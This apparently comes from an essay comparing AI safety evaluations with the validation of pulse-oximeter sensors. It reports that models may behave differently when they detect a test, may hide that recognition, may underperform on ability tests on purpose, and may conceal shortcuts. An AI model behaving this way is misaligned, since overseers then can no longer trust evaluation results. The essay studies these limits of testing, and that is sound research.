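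A model can also behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a finger absorbs light the same way whether or not it is in a study. The network warns that a model may change its behaviour when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and may recognise a test without writing that it has. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that capable models may hold back on tests of ability. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on the same possibility.

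The remedies for sensors would solve only some of the problems with AI safety evaluations. Researchers can measure an oximeter's error on a few hundred people and expect about the same error in others with similar skin and blood flow. An evaluator who measures how often one model hides its shortcuts can't assume the same rate for the next model, or even for the same model after more training. Better records of failed runs and regular checks of the answer key would fix many faults in ability tests, but they wouldn't show whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
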